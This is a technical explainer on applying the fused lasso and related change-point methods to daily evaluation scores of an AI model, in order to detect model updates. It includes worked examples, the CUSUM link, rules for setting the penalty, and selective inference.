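One of the method's two origins is a 1992 proposal by Rudin, Osher and Fatemi to remove noise from images by penalising their total variation. For a series of numbers, total variation is the sum of the absolute changes from each number to the next. Penalising it smooths the flat parts of an image while keeping the edges sharp. An overnight model update produces a similar sharp change in a series of scores.

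Statisticians arrived at the same penalty by extending the lasso, a 1996 regression method that penalises the absolute size of each coefficient and so sets many of them to zero. In 2005, Tibshirani and co-authors added a penalty on the differences between neighbouring coefficients and called the result the fused lasso. *Efficient Implementations of the Generalized Lasso Dual Path Algorithm* (Arnold and Tibshirani, 2014) also lists a 1996 paper by Land and Friedman among the early references for the fused lasso.

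The 2005 version had two penalties. For a series of measurements, Hoefling (2009), in *A path algorithm for the Fused Lasso Signal Approximator*, writes it as

½ Σ (*y*_*t* − μ_*t*)² + λ_1 Σ |μ_*t*| + λ_2 Σ |μ_*t* − μ_(*t*−1)|.

The extra term pulls every level towards zero. This suits one of the method's main early uses, finding stretches of DNA that a tumour has gained or lost, because the data are log ratios of diseased to healthy tissue and zero means no difference. There is no reason to pull a pass rate of 58% towards zero, which would mean that the model fails every item.

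Leaving the term out loses no information about jumps. Hoefling states a theorem that the term can be added afterwards by moving each fitted level towards zero by λ_1, stopping at zero. With λ_1 = 5, the levels 58 and 52 would become 53 and 47, so the jump would keep its size and date. Researchers now often call the two-penalty version the sparse fused lasso and the version without the extra term the fused lasso.

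Harchaoui and Lévy-Leduc applied this version to change points. They limited the total size of the jumps instead of the number of jumps, which turns the problem into an ordinary lasso. The level on any day is the first level plus all the jumps so far, so the jumps are the coefficients, and the lasso sets most of them to zero. This is faster than the standard way of finding the best fit with a limited number of jumps, which takes time that grows with the square of the length of the series. The difference matters for series with many thousands of points, but either calculation is trivial for 60 daily scores, so speed is not a reason to use the fused lasso here.

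### The fit at every penalty

Following the fit as λ rises from zero shows how the flat stretches form. Hoefling derives a simple rule for it. For each unit of λ, the level of a stretch moves by

(number of higher neighbours − number of lower neighbours) / length of the stretch.

As λ increases, a stretch's level rises if both neighbouring stretches are higher, falls if both are lower, and stays the same if one is higher and the other lower. The first and last stretches have only one neighbour, so their levels move towards that neighbour's. When two neighbouring stretches reach the same level, they merge and stay merged as λ increases further.

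At λ = 0, each of the six days is its own stretch. Day 4, with a score of 50, lies between 62 and 52, so its level rises by 2 for each unit of λ. Day 5, with 52, lies between 50 and 48, so its level falls by 2. They start two points apart and approach each other at 4 points per unit, so they meet at λ = 0.5, at a level of 51. Repeating the calculation after each merger gives the whole path:

| λ | Fitted levels, days 1 to 6 | Merger |
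|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 58, 62, 50, 52, 48 | none |
| 0.5 | 59.5, 59, 61, 51, 51, 48.5 | days 4 and 5 |
| 0.67 | 59.3, 59.3, 60.7, 51, 51, 48.7 | days 1 and 2 |
| 1.2 | 59.6, 59.6, 59.6, 51, 51, 49.2 | day 3 joins days 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 59, 59, 59, 51, 51, 51 | day 6 joins days 4 and 5 |
| 15 | 55, 55, 55, 55, 55, 55 | the two halves |

From λ = 3 up to λ = 15, the fit has a single change, between days 3 and 4. Over this range, the two levels each move toward the other by a third of a point per unit of λ, reaching 58 and 52 at λ = 6 and meeting at 55 at λ = 15. The last two mergers are far apart in λ because the real shift is much larger than the fluctuations around it. In a longer and noisier record, this gap would usually be less clear, and the choice of λ would matter more.

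### Checking a fit

There is a quick way to check whether a proposed fit is the best one, without searching through alternatives. Call the difference between a score and its fitted level the residual, and write *R*_*k* for the running sum of residuals up to day *k*:

*R*_*k* = Σ_(*t*≤*k*) (*y*_*t* − μ_*t*).

Suppose an analyst raises the first *k* levels together by a tiny amount. The misfit term changes at the rate −*R*_*k*, and the only jump that changes is the one between days *k* and *k* + 1. If the fit drops there, the drop gets larger and the penalty grows at the rate λ. These two effects must cancel at the best fit, so *R*_*k* = λ. If the fit rises there, the same argument gives *R*_*k* = −λ. If there is no jump, moving the levels in either direction creates one and raises the penalty at the rate λ, so neither move lowers the sum of misfit and penalty as long as *R*_*k* is between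 −λ and λ. Raising all *n* levels together changes no jump, so *R*_*n* must be zero.

A fit is therefore optimal when three conditions hold:

- The running sum stays between −λ and λ.
- It equals λ wherever the fit drops and −λ wherever it rises.
- It ends at zero.

*Extensions of smoothing via taut strings* (Dümbgen and Kovac, 2008) proves conditions of this kind for a broad class of fits, including this one. Because the objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, a fit that no small change can improve is the best fit overall, so the conditions are sufficient as well as necessary.

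For the six scores at λ = 6, the check looks like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60 | 58 | 62 | 50 | 52 | 48 |
| Fitted level | 58 | 58 | 58 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Residual | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Running sum | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The running sum reaches 6 after day 3, exactly where the fit drops, and ends at zero. The fit is optimal.

The check also shows when a fit has too few jumps. At λ = 2, a single jump after day 3 would need levels of 59⅓ and 50⅔. The running sum after day 5 would then be 2⅔, above the limit, so the best fit must have another jump. According to the path, that jump is between days 5 and 6.

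The fused lasso responds to lasting shifts because their effects add up in the running sum. A single low score moves the sum once, and the sum stays near its new value if later scores vary around the usual level. A lasting drop pushes the sum in the same direction every day, so even a small drop eventually takes it past the limit for a flat fit.

### Why the reported jump is too small

The shrinkage in the example follows a general formula. Suppose that the fit has one drop, after *a* days with an average score of *A* and before *b* days with a lower average, *B*. If the fitted levels are *u* and *v*, the part of the objective that depends on them is

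½*a*(*A* − *u*)² + ½*b*(*B* − *v*)² + λ(*u* − *v*).

Setting the slopes in *u* and *v* to zero gives

*u* = *A* − λ/*a* and *v* = *B* + λ/*b*.

Each level moves towards the other by λ divided by its length in days. The reported drop is

(*A* − *B*) − λ(1/*a* + 1/*b*),

and it disappears when λ reaches (*A* − *B*)*ab*/(*a* + *b*). In the six-day example, this is 10 × 9/6 = 15.

The shrinkage is worst for short stretches. Suppose the 60-day running example has no noise, the score drops from 58 to 48, and λ is 60, a value chosen only for illustration. If the drop comes halfway through, the estimated drop is 6 points. It falls to 2.8 points when only ten days remain after the drop, and to zero when only five remain. The penalty therefore shrinks an update from the past week the most, though that is usually the update someone monitoring the model most wants to know about.

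Temporary changes shrink even more, because a dip has a higher level on each side and the fit raises it by 2λ divided by its length. Suppose the model scores 58 for 25 days, 48 for ten days, and 58 again for the last 25. At λ = 40, the fit raises the dip by 8 points and lowers the outer levels by 1.6 points each, so the 10-point drop appears as 0.4 points. If the model had stayed at 48 until day 60, the fit would have shown a drop of 7.3 points. The fused lasso may therefore show almost no trace of a bad update that the provider rolls back after ten days.

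When a stretch of scores lies between a higher level and a lower one, the penalty pulls its fitted level up and down equally, so the level stays at the stretch's average. If an update lowers scores in two stages, the fit therefore leaves the middle level unchanged and shrinks only the first and last levels toward it.

The usual remedy is to take only the dates from the fused lasso and average the scores between them. For the six days, this restores 60 and 50. Hyun and colleagues use the difference between such averages as the size of the change to test. But because the fused lasso chose the dates using the same scores, the difference tends to look too large, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence.

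Other researchers change the penalty itself. Liu and colleagues, who warn of "substantial estimation bias" from the shrinkage, try a logarithmic penalty, which grows more slowly as a jump gets larger. This makes the objective non-convex, so a local optimum may not be the best fit overall. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* describes a method that runs the fused lasso repeatedly, adjusting the penalty weight on each possible jump after every run. This can separate strong jumps from weak ones better than a single weight, but it makes the final fit harder to check by hand.

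### The first jump and the CUSUM

The CUSUM is one of the oldest tools for finding a change in an average. It compares the running total of the scores with what the total would be if every score equalled the overall mean *ȳ*:

*C*_*k* = Σ_(*t*≤*k*) *y*_*t* − *kȳ*.

For the six scores, whose mean is 55, the absolute CUSUM values are 5, 8, 15, 10, 7 and 0. The largest is 15, after day 3. The fused lasso's last remaining jump was also after day 3, and it disappeared at λ = 15. For any series, as λ falls from a very high value, the first jump appears at the date where the absolute CUSUM is largest. The optimality conditions give a short proof.

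When the fit is flat at the overall mean, the running sum of residuals *R*_*k* equals the CUSUM *C*_*k*. The flat fit is therefore optimal as long as no |*C*_*k*| exceeds λ. When λ is below the largest |*C*_*k*|, the fit must contain a jump.

To find where the jump appears, suppose |*C*_*k*| reaches its maximum only at *k* = *m*. The fitted levels change continuously with λ, so when λ is just below this maximum, every *R*_*k* is still close to *C*_*k*. For every other *k*, |*C*_*k*| is below the maximum by some margin, so |*R*_*k*| is still below λ. A jump can occur only where |*R*_*k*| equals λ, and the fit must have a jump somewhere, so the jump is after day *m*. If several days tie for the maximum, more than one jump can appear at the same λ.

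Tibshirani and Taylor (2010), in *The solution path of the generalized lasso*, build the rest of the path by continuing to lower λ. Whenever the running sum reaches the limit at another date, they add a jump there. Once a jump appears, it remains as λ falls, so the fused lasso produces a list of candidate dates in the order their jumps appear.

The order of this list has a bias. The CUSUM can also be written as

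*C*_*k* = [*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n*] × (average up to day *k* − average after day *k*).

The factor in square brackets is largest in the middle of the record. With 60 days, it is 15 at day 30 and 4.6 at day 55. Binary segmentation, another method, which repeatedly splits the series in two, uses the square root of this factor. Its statistic is therefore equally noisy at every date, whereas the CUSUM behind the fused lasso is noisier in the middle.

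In the running example, suppose the model's score drops by ten points after day 55. The CUSUM then has an expected value of 46 and a standard deviation of 15 at day 55, compared with 25 and 27 at day 30, when nothing changed. About one time in five, the CUSUM will be larger at day 30 than at day 55, and day 30 is only one of many days where this can happen. The first jump on the path is therefore a poor guide to the date of a very recent update.

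The link to the CUSUM is still useful for setting the penalty λ. Statisticians know how large the CUSUM's maximum tends to be when nothing has changed, so they can work out how often a given λ would produce a jump by chance.

### Computing the fit with a taut string

The path gives the fit at every λ. If an analyst has already chosen one λ, there is a faster method, which can be pictured as pulling a string tight through a tube. The analyst first plots the running total of the scores against time. For the six days, the total starts at 0 and goes through 60, 118, 180, 230, 282 and 330. The tube extends λ above and below each of these points, except at the start and the end, where it narrows to the exact total. When the string is pulled tight, its slope on each day is the fitted level, and each bend is a jump.

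*Modular proximal optimization for multidimensional total-variation regularization* (Barbero and Sra, 2014) derives this taut-string picture from the objective. *On the Taut String Interpretation of the One-dimensional Rudin-Osher-Fatemi Model* (2017) proves the same equivalence for signals in continuous time. The equivalence follows from the optimality conditions. The gap between the running total of the scores and the string is the running sum of residuals. The conditions keep that sum between −λ and λ, so the string stays inside the tube, and they allow the string to bend only where it touches a wall.

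Finding the string takes one pass through the data. The method moves forward one day at a time and records which slopes would keep a straight line inside the tube so far. With λ = 6, the calculation goes as follows:

1. On day 1 the tube runs from 54 to 66, so the slope can be anything from 54 to 66.
2. On day 2 it runs from 112 to 124. Dividing by two days narrows the slope to between 56 and 62.
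3. On day 3 it runs from 174 to 186, which raises the minimum slope to 58. The maximum stays at 62.
4. On day 4 it runs from 224 to 236, which lowers the maximum slope to 59.
5. On day 5 it runs from 276 to 288, which would lower the maximum to 57.6. This is below the minimum of 58, so no straight line fits.
6. The string must therefore bend at the point that set the minimum, the floor of the tube on day 3. The first level is 174/3 = 58.
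7. The method starts again from that point. Days 4 and 5 allow slopes between 51 and 57. On day 6 the string has to end at exactly 330, which requires a slope of (330 − 174)/3 = 52. This is allowed, so the second level is 52.

At a fixed λ, the scores up to day 5 are enough to force the bend at day 3, so a monitor that refits the series every morning will keep finding it whatever the later scores are. But later scores can sometimes remove a jump near the end of the record. A fit to the first four days would already show a drop, from 58 to 56, because the string has to end at the exact total on the last day. If the fifth score had been 62 instead of 52, the next morning's fit would have been flat at 58.4.

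Condat's *A Direct Algorithm for 1D Total Variation Denoising* uses this method of restarting after each bend, although Condat derived it without the string. Barbero and Sra show that Condat's algorithm and the string version are equivalent. The method goes back over some days after each restart, so in the worst case its running time grows with the square of the length of the series. The older taut-string method avoids this repetition by keeping more information about the walls of the tube, so its running time is proportional to the length. Johnson's *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for the Fused Lasso and L 0-Segmentation* (2013) gives a different algorithm whose running time is also proportional to the length.

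None of these differences matters for a daily test. In 2009, Hoefling's path algorithm took 0.0006 seconds to produce fits at 50 values of λ for a series of 100 points, while a general-purpose optimiser took 17 seconds. The direct methods also make neighbouring days exactly equal where the fit has no jump, whereas a general optimiser may leave tiny differences, and the analyst then has to decide which ones to ignore. Arnold and Tibshirani's genlasso package for R computes the whole path, and Barbero and Sra's proxTV library computes the fit for a single λ and can be called from C++, Matlab or Python.

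### Pass-or-fail counts

Each daily score represents a count of correct answers. On a 50-item test, the six scores correspond to 30, 29, 31, 25, 26 and 24. Squared error treats the noise as the same at every score level, although a pass rate near 95% varies less than one near 50%. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of passes in a fixed number of independent attempts with equal chances of success, might seem a better choice.

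For a test of *m* items, write *x*_*t* for the number of correct answers on day *t* and θ_*t* for the log-odds of a correct answer. The binomial version minimises

Σ [*m* ln(1 + e^(θ_*t*)) − *x*_*t*θ_*t*] + λ_B Σ |θ_*t* − θ_(*t*−1)|.

The first sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed counts, apart from a constant. The second sum penalizes jumps, measured in log-odds instead of percentage points, with weight λ_B.

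Dümbgen and Kovac show that this requires no new calculation, because the analyst can run the ordinary fused lasso on the pass rates and convert the fitted levels to log-odds. This works because the slope of each term in the first sum is the expected number of correct answers minus the actual number, which is *m* times the ordinary residual with its sign reversed. So the running-sum conditions are the same in both versions when λ_B is *m* times λ, with λ expressed as a fraction. In the example, λ_B is 50 × 0.06 = 3 items, and the levels are again 58% and 52%, or log-odds of 0.32 and 0.08. The conversion works even if the model scores 0% or 100% on some days, because the fitted levels always lie strictly between the lowest and highest scores, unless all the scores are equal.

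The binomial version therefore cannot find a jump that the ordinary version misses at the matching penalty. The difference in noise between levels matters only when the analyst chooses λ and judges how surprising a jump is.

### Days with unequal numbers of runs

A monitor may run its test once on most days and several times on others. If *y*_*t* is the average score on day *t* and *w*_*t* is the number of runs, the objective becomes

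½ Σ *w*_*t*(*y*_*t* − μ_*t*)² + λ Σ |μ_*t* − μ_(*t*−1)|.

This gives the same fit as entering every run separately and requiring all runs on one day to share a level. The running sum now adds up *w*_*t* times each residual, and the penalty moves each level by λ divided by the number of runs in its stretch, not the number of days. Suppose the monitor ran the test three times on day 4 and those runs averaged 50. The second stretch would contain five runs, still averaging 50, and its fitted level at λ = 6 would be 50 + 6/5 = 51.2 instead of 52. If the number of items varies instead, for example because server faults cut some tests short, the analyst can use the number of items as the weight. A day with no results has a weight of zero and can be left out.

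Weighting each day by its number of runs is appropriate only if three runs on one day are as informative as single runs on three days. If some of the noise affects all of a day's runs together, the weight should be inversely proportional to the variance of the day's average. Using the earlier figures of 4.4 points of noise from the answers and 5.4 points from day-to-day variation, a day with three runs should get about 1.4 times the weight of a day with one, rather than three times.

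The standard fused lasso squares the misfit, so a single very low score can distort the fit. Dümbgen and Kovac give a version that uses absolute errors and estimates medians instead of means. It is less sensitive to such a score, but its estimates are less precise when the noise is close to normal.

The penalty for a jump can also vary by date. Barbero and Sra's library accepts a separate penalty for each pair of neighbouring days, so the tube can be narrower on some dates than on others. An analyst could set a lower penalty on the date of an announced release. If the penalty for a jump after day 3 were 3 per point instead of 6, the fitted levels in the example would be 59 and 51. The analyst would have to set these penalties before looking at the scores, because lowering the penalty wherever the scores seem to shift would make a false detection more likely.

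## Setting the penalty and checking the reported changes

The number of updates the fused lasso reports depends on λ, so an analyst who tries several values and keeps the most convincing result can find an update in almost any series of scores. The analyst should therefore fix a rule for choosing λ before looking at the scores, and then check whether the reported jumps are real.

### Limiting false alarms

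The fit contains a jump only when λ is below the largest absolute CUSUM, so a monitor can limit false alarms by setting λ above the values this maximum usually reaches when nothing has changed.

If the true level is constant, it cancels out of the CUSUM and only noise remains:

*C*_*k* = Σ_(*t*≤*k*) ε_*t* − (*k*/*n*) Σ_(*t*≤*n*) ε_*t*.

The first sum is a random walk, which adds new noise every day. The second term subtracts a straight line so that the path returns to zero on the last day. Rojas and Wahlberg, in *On change point detection using the fused lasso method*, call such a path a random bridge. If the noise is independent, the standard deviation of the path on day *k* is σ√(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n*). It is greatest in the middle of the record, where it is σ√*n*/2.

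Dividing the path by σ√*n* removes the effect of the noise level and the length of the record. As *n* grows, the rescaled path behaves more and more like a Brownian bridge, a continuous random path that starts and ends at zero. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* uses this limit to get critical values for the CUSUM test, and the same values work for λ. A Brownian bridge rises above a height *x* with probability e^(−2*x*²). The chance that it goes beyond *x* in either direction is very nearly twice that, because few paths do both. Setting 2e^(−2*x*²) equal to 0.05 gives *x* = √(ln(40)/2) = 1.358, so the penalty is

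λ = 1.358σ√*n*.

In the running example, λ is 1.358 × 7 × √60 = 73.6. It would be 66.4 for a 10% false-alarm rate and 88.3 for a 1% rate.

For 60 daily scores, the formula is slightly conservative. It assumes a continuous path, but a path that moves once a day has lower peaks on average, and the usual correction for this lowers the chance of a false jump from the nominal 5% to about 3%. An error in σ matters more. If the monitor underestimates σ by 11%, a typical error when estimating it from successive differences, the chance given by the formula rises from 5% to about 11%.

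Serial dependence does the most damage. If each day's noise has a correlation of ρ with the next day's, long sums of noise vary more by a factor of √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), and λ has to rise by the same factor:

| Correlation between successive days | λ for a 5% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate at λ = 73.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 90.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 127.5 | 57% |

These figures use the long-record approximation and assume a known σ. If σ were instead estimated from successive differences, a correlation of 0.5 would make that estimate too low as well, and the false-alarm rate would reach about 90%. Claiming a 5% error rate therefore requires checking for serial dependence.

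### Simulating the penalty

A monitor with a long stretch of scores from a period without updates can replace the formula with a simulation:

1. Subtract the average of the stable stretch from each of its scores.
2. Build an artificial 60-day record by drawing from these deviations at random, with replacement.
3. Compute the largest absolute CUSUM of the artificial record.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and set λ to the value that only 5% of the maxima exceed.

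This accounts for the actual shape of the noise, including the skew when scores are close to 100%. Drawing whole weeks preserves most of any serial dependence, which drawing single days would destroy. However, the simulation's accuracy is limited by the stable stretch. Thirty days of scores leave σ uncertain by about 13%, however many artificial records the monitor generates, and because updates can be silent, the monitor cannot be certain that the stretch was stable.

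Without a stable stretch, the monitor can shuffle the full record. If nothing has changed and the noise is independent, every order of the scores is equally likely. The share of shuffles whose largest CUSUM is at least as high as that of the original record is then a valid *p*-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme when nothing has changed. This requires no estimate of σ. But a real shift makes the shuffled scores more variable, which raises the threshold. A ten-point drop halfway through the running example would raise the 5% threshold from about 74 to about 90, so the test would miss more small shifts.

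Simulation can also set λ for a monitor that refits the series every morning, which the formula cannot do. An analyst can refit each artificial record in the same way and raise λ until only 5% of the records ever produce an alarm.

### Choosing λ by prediction

Cross-validation, a standard way of tuning statistical models, selects the λ with the lowest prediction error. In the five-fold version, for each candidate λ, the analyst hides every fifth score, fits the model to the others, predicts the hidden scores from the fitted levels around them, and repeats this until every score has been hidden once.

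Choosing λ by how well the fit predicts scores tends to give too small a penalty for detecting updates. A higher λ removes false jumps, but it also shrinks the real ones, which makes predictions worse on every day of the record. Suppose the running example has a ten-point drop halfway through and the fit has one jump in the right place. At λ = 73.6, shrinkage puts each fitted level off by 2.5 points, which adds up to about 360 squared points of error over 60 days. At λ = 30, the total is 60. Each false jump adds an extra level, which increases the error by σ², or 49 squared points, on average if the jump's date is fixed. Lowering λ from 73.6 to 30 would therefore improve the predictions even if it let in five or six false jumps.

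Lin, Sharpnack and colleagues (2016) found this effect in simulations in *Approximate Recovery in Changepoint Problems, from ℓ2 Estimation Error Rates*. They generated series of 100 to 10,000 points with five equal stretches at levels 0, 2, 4, 1 and 4, added noise with a standard deviation of 2, and chose λ by five-fold cross-validation. They then measured the largest distance from any fitted change to the nearest true one, or from any true change to the nearest fitted one. This distance grew almost in proportion to the length of the series, so longer series did not eliminate the stray jumps.

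*The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) explains the penalty's appeal as computational, because penalising the total size of the jumps is a convex substitute for penalising their number. The penalty was not designed to balance false alarms against missed changes, and *Detecting possibly frequent change-points* (2018) judges it not optimal for that purpose. A well-chosen λ controls the first jump but does not make the penalty optimal for this trade-off.

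### The Bayesian information criterion

Another common rule is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a charge for complexity to the misfit. When the noise is normal and σ is known, it amounts to minimising

Σ (*y*_*t* − μ_*t*)²/σ² + *k* ln *n*,

where *k* is the number of quantities that the analyst estimates. The analyst computes this for each set of jumps on the fused lasso's path and keeps the set with the lowest value.

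Each jump adds two parameters to the model, a level and a date, and the BIC adds a penalty of σ² ln *n* for each. With 60 days, ln *n* is 4.1, so a jump has to reduce the sum of squares by at least 8.2σ². By a rough calculation, somewhat under 10% of unchanged records would then show a false jump. Some analysts count only the level, which halves the requirement to 4.1σ² and produces a false jump in at least 20% of unchanged records. The BIC therefore also sets a false-alarm rate, which the analyst has not chosen and may not know.

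The analyst should compute the misfit from the plain averages between jumps, not from the shrunken levels. Otherwise the BIC will favour a low λ for the same reason that cross-validation does.

Serial dependence is a problem here too. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* gives an example from climate research. An apparent surge in the rate of global warming after the change around 1974 is not statistically significant once researchers allow for a correlation of about 0.53 between successive values in the temperature record. The surge would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

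Wild Contrast Maximization, which the dissertation reviews, uses the gaps between the BIC scores of different sets of jumps. Sets that differ only by false jumps tend to have similar scores, while a real change produces a large gap. The method also estimates the correlation from the fit with more jumps, because leaving out a real change makes the noise look more persistent than it is. This makes the method more likely to attribute a shift in the evaluation scores to a change than to correlated noise, and a monitor worried about false accusations might prefer the opposite.

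### What the theory guarantees

Harchaoui and Lévy-Leduc proved that the fused lasso can find change points approximately. If the fit has as many jumps as there are true changes, then under suitable conditions every fitted date falls within about (ln *n*)² observations of the true one, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of observations, *n*, grows. If the fit has too many jumps, each true change still has a jump nearby, but the other jumps can be anywhere.

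This is of little use for a 60-day record, where (ln *n*)² is 17 days. Lin and colleagues also object to the conditions, because an analyst cannot ensure that the number of jumps is right and the proof works best with a very small λ. For a ten-point drop in the running example, the suggested scaling gives a λ of about 20, at which the fused lasso is almost certain to report a jump even when nothing has changed.

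Lin and colleagues therefore studied penalties that grow in proportion to √*n*, as the false-alarm rule does. They proved that each true change then has a fitted jump within a distance of order ln *n* × ln ln *n* / *H*², where *H* is the size of the smallest change relative to the noise. *A Sharp Error Analysis for the Fused Lasso* (Lin, Sharpnack and colleagues, 2017) shows that the method's error in estimating the levels is within a factor of ln ln *n* of the best possible rate. Neither result rules out extra jumps.

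Whether extra jumps disappear in long records depends on the direction of the changes. Rojas and Wahlberg proved that if successive changes alternate between rises and drops, some λ puts every jump close to a true change, with probability approaching 1 as the record grows. The penalty has to grow slightly faster than √*n*, because a penalty proportional to √*n* keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% instead of reducing it to zero. The result applies to a single update and to a bad update that the provider later rolls back, if the periods before and after each change are long enough.

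Even then, the reported dates are approximate. The running sum of residuals approaches its limit steadily in the days before a change, so a little noise can push it past the limit a day or two early. This is also why small extra steps tend to cluster around a real one.

### The staircase problem

The guarantee fails if two successive changes go in the same direction. Rojas and Wahlberg illustrate this with two simulated series of 4,000 points and a noise level of 1. In the first, the level goes from 1 to 2 after 1,000 points and back to 1 after 2,000. With λ at a third of the value that would remove every jump, the fit located both changes reasonably precisely. In the second, the last level is 3 instead of 1, so the series rises twice, and the fit added false steps between the two rises.

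The running sum of residuals shows why. If the score drops twice, the sum must equal λ at both drops and must not exceed λ between them. In a dip between two higher levels, shrinkage would pull the sum away from the limit after the first change. In the middle of a staircase, the shrinkage from the two drops cancels, so only chance keeps the sum below the limit. Each time noise would take it above λ, the fit has to add another drop.

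A classical result about random walks gives the odds. If the two real drops are in the right places and the middle stretch lasts *L* days, the chance of no false step between them is 1/*L*. For a middle stretch of 20 days, a clean fit happens one time in 20, and for 1,000 days, one time in 1,000. The average number of false steps is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*L*,

as long as λ is large enough for the sum to stay clear of the opposite limit. That is 2.6 false steps for 20 days and 6.5 for 1,000. Raising λ does not help unless it removes a real step as well, because both ends of the middle stretch move with the limit.

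An analyst might not mind the false steps that are close to real ones, and Rojas and Wahlberg's proof allows for these. Let *c* be the length of the shortest stretch and ε the permitted error in a date, both as shares of the record. For long records and small ε, the chance that the middle has no other jumps is at most π²ε/(*c* − ε). With three equal stretches and a permitted error of 1% of the record, this upper limit is about 31%, however much data the monitor collects.

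Staircases are likely in this application. If a provider points an alias to a better model several times a year and the test measures the improvement, the scores will rise in steps. A gradual rollout also produces a staircase. The false steps go in the same direction as the real ones, so the fit still correctly shows whether the score rose or fell over the whole period, but the analyst cannot report the number of steps as the number of updates.

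### Filtering and refitting

A filter can remove many of the small steps. Lin and colleagues compare the fitted levels just before and after each candidate date:

*F*_*k* = (average fitted level over the next *b* days) − (average fitted level over the *b* days up to *k*).

They keep a date only if the absolute value of *F*_*k* reaches a threshold. An isolated false step of one point gives a value of about 1 and is removed, whereas several small steps around a real drop add up to a large value. Their experiments use a window of a quarter of (ln *n*)², which is 11 observations for a series of 774 and 4 days for a series of 60. The filter cannot assess a jump within *b* days of either end.

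The threshold is set by shuffling the residuals, adding them back to the fitted levels, refitting, and recording the largest filter value at points far from the original jumps. After about a hundred shuffles, the threshold is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed.

In the simulations with five levels, the filter greatly reduced the distance between fitted and true changes once the series had more than about 1,000 points. In one example with 774 points, it removed a false jump near point 250, in the middle of the staircase from 0 to 2 to 4. But in 500 trials at that length, 26% of the filtered fits had a jump far from any true change, compared with the 5% the threshold was meant to allow, and only 70% detected all four changes. One likely reason is that the shuffling procedure counts every original jump as real, even the false ones, and so measures errors only elsewhere.

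The changes in those simulations were 1 to 1.5 times the noise level, similar to a ten-point drop when σ is 7. But each stretch had about 155 points, compared with 20 or 30 days in a short monitoring record. The filter will probably do worse on a short record, so a monitor should test it on simulated records of the right length.

Refitting the averages between jumps, as Rojas and Wahlberg do to get their "polished" estimates, corrects the size of a change but does not remove any false dates. Harchaoui and Lévy-Leduc run the fused lasso with a deliberately high limit on the number of jumps, then search only among those dates for the combination that fits best without shrinkage. On a standard simulated series of 1,000 points with 11 changes and little noise, they first fitted a fused lasso with 11 jumps. The true change farthest from any fitted jump was, on average, about 20 points from the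 nearest one. The second step reduced this distance to almost zero.

The second step still needs a rule for how many dates to keep. With only 60 scores, an analyst could also skip the fused lasso and search all the dates, so a method that penalises the number of jumps directly might be better.

### Reweighting the penalty

Reweighting tackles the shrinkage and the small steps together. After an initial fit, the analyst gives each possible jump its own weight, fits again with the penalty

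λ Σ *w*_*t*|μ_*t* − μ_(*t*−1)|,

and repeats until the jumps stop changing. The weight is roughly 1 divided by the size of the jump in the previous fit. A ten-point jump gets a weight of 0.1 and a one-point jump a weight of 1, so each adds about λ to the objective if it keeps its size. The penalty then comes close to a fixed price per jump. Large jumps shrink less than before, and a false step that contributes little to the fit disappears.

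Reweighting depends on the first fit. A date with no jump in that fit gets an infinite weight, or a very large one if the analyst adds a small constant to the jump size to avoid dividing by zero. If the first λ is too high, the final fit may therefore miss a real change. If it is too low, noise can create a large false jump, which reweighting then penalizes only lightly. The 1.358σ√*n* rule does not apply to the reweighted fit, so the analyst has to simulate the false-alarm rate of the whole procedure.

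The iteratively reweighted fused lasso in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* uses this idea to look for fits with a low BIC. It can also estimate a trend, a seasonal pattern and serial dependence in the same model, so it can fit a slow drift as a trend instead of a series of steps. Grantham, Clarke and Shi report accurate detection in simulations that include all three. The method also found changes in the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa, Hawaii, that line up with volcanic eruptions and the El Niño cycle. These results are encouraging, but 60 daily scores would give the method far less data for separating a trend from a shift than a long climate record does.

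Milfont and Veiga (2025), in *Structural breaks detection and variable selection in dynamic linear regression*, tested a related method on shorter series. They simulated regressions whose coefficients changed between four periods of 30 or 50 observations, with 100 series for each of 18 designs. With 50 observations per period and only two relevant variables, the average bias was 0.03 to 0.04, against 0.09 to 0.12 for the ordinary version of the method. With ten relevant variables the ranking reversed, at 0.22 to 0.38 against 0.23 to 0.27 for most designs. A single score series is closer to the two-variable case because it has only one level to estimate, but these figures measure errors in the coefficients, not the false-alarm rate.

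### Why an ordinary test overstates the evidence

An ordinary test of whether the averages before and after a jump differ assumes that the analyst chose the date without looking at the scores, but the fused lasso uses the scores to choose it. The resulting error is easy to calculate for the first jump on the path. Let *Z* be the difference between the two averages divided by its standard deviation. It equals the CUSUM at that date divided by the CUSUM's own standard deviation, which is never more than σ√*n*/2. If the jump appears at λ = 1.358σ√*n*, then |*Z*| is at least 2 × 1.358, or about 2.72, and the two-sided *p*-value is below 0.007. Every false alarm at this λ is therefore significant at the 1% level, so the test adds no evidence beyond the jump having appeared.

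Hyun and colleagues show the same thing in DNA copy number data from a human cell line. They tested two locations on chromosome 14 that a change-point method had picked out. Examination of the chromosomes had confirmed a change at only one of them. At the other, an ordinary *t*-test gave a *p*-value of 0.0005, while two tests that accounted for how the locations were selected gave 0.050 and 0.027.

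### Selective inference

These tests are a form of selective inference, which measures how unusual a difference is among records that would have led the analyst to test the same date. Hyun, G'Sell and Tibshirani developed it for the fused lasso in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection and Other Generalized Lasso Problems* (2016). The method is feasible because each step of the path depends on comparisons between sums of scores, such as whether the CUSUM is larger at day 30 than at day 31. Each comparison is a linear inequality, so the records that produce the same jumps in the same directions form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.

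The six scores 60, 58, 62, 50, 52 and 48 make a small enough example to do by hand. The first jump is a drop after day 3, and the averages differ by ten points. Keep the pattern within each half fixed and let the drop between the halves be *d*. The CUSUM values after days 1 to 5 are then

*d*/2, *d* − 2, 1.5*d*, *d*, and *d*/2 + 2.

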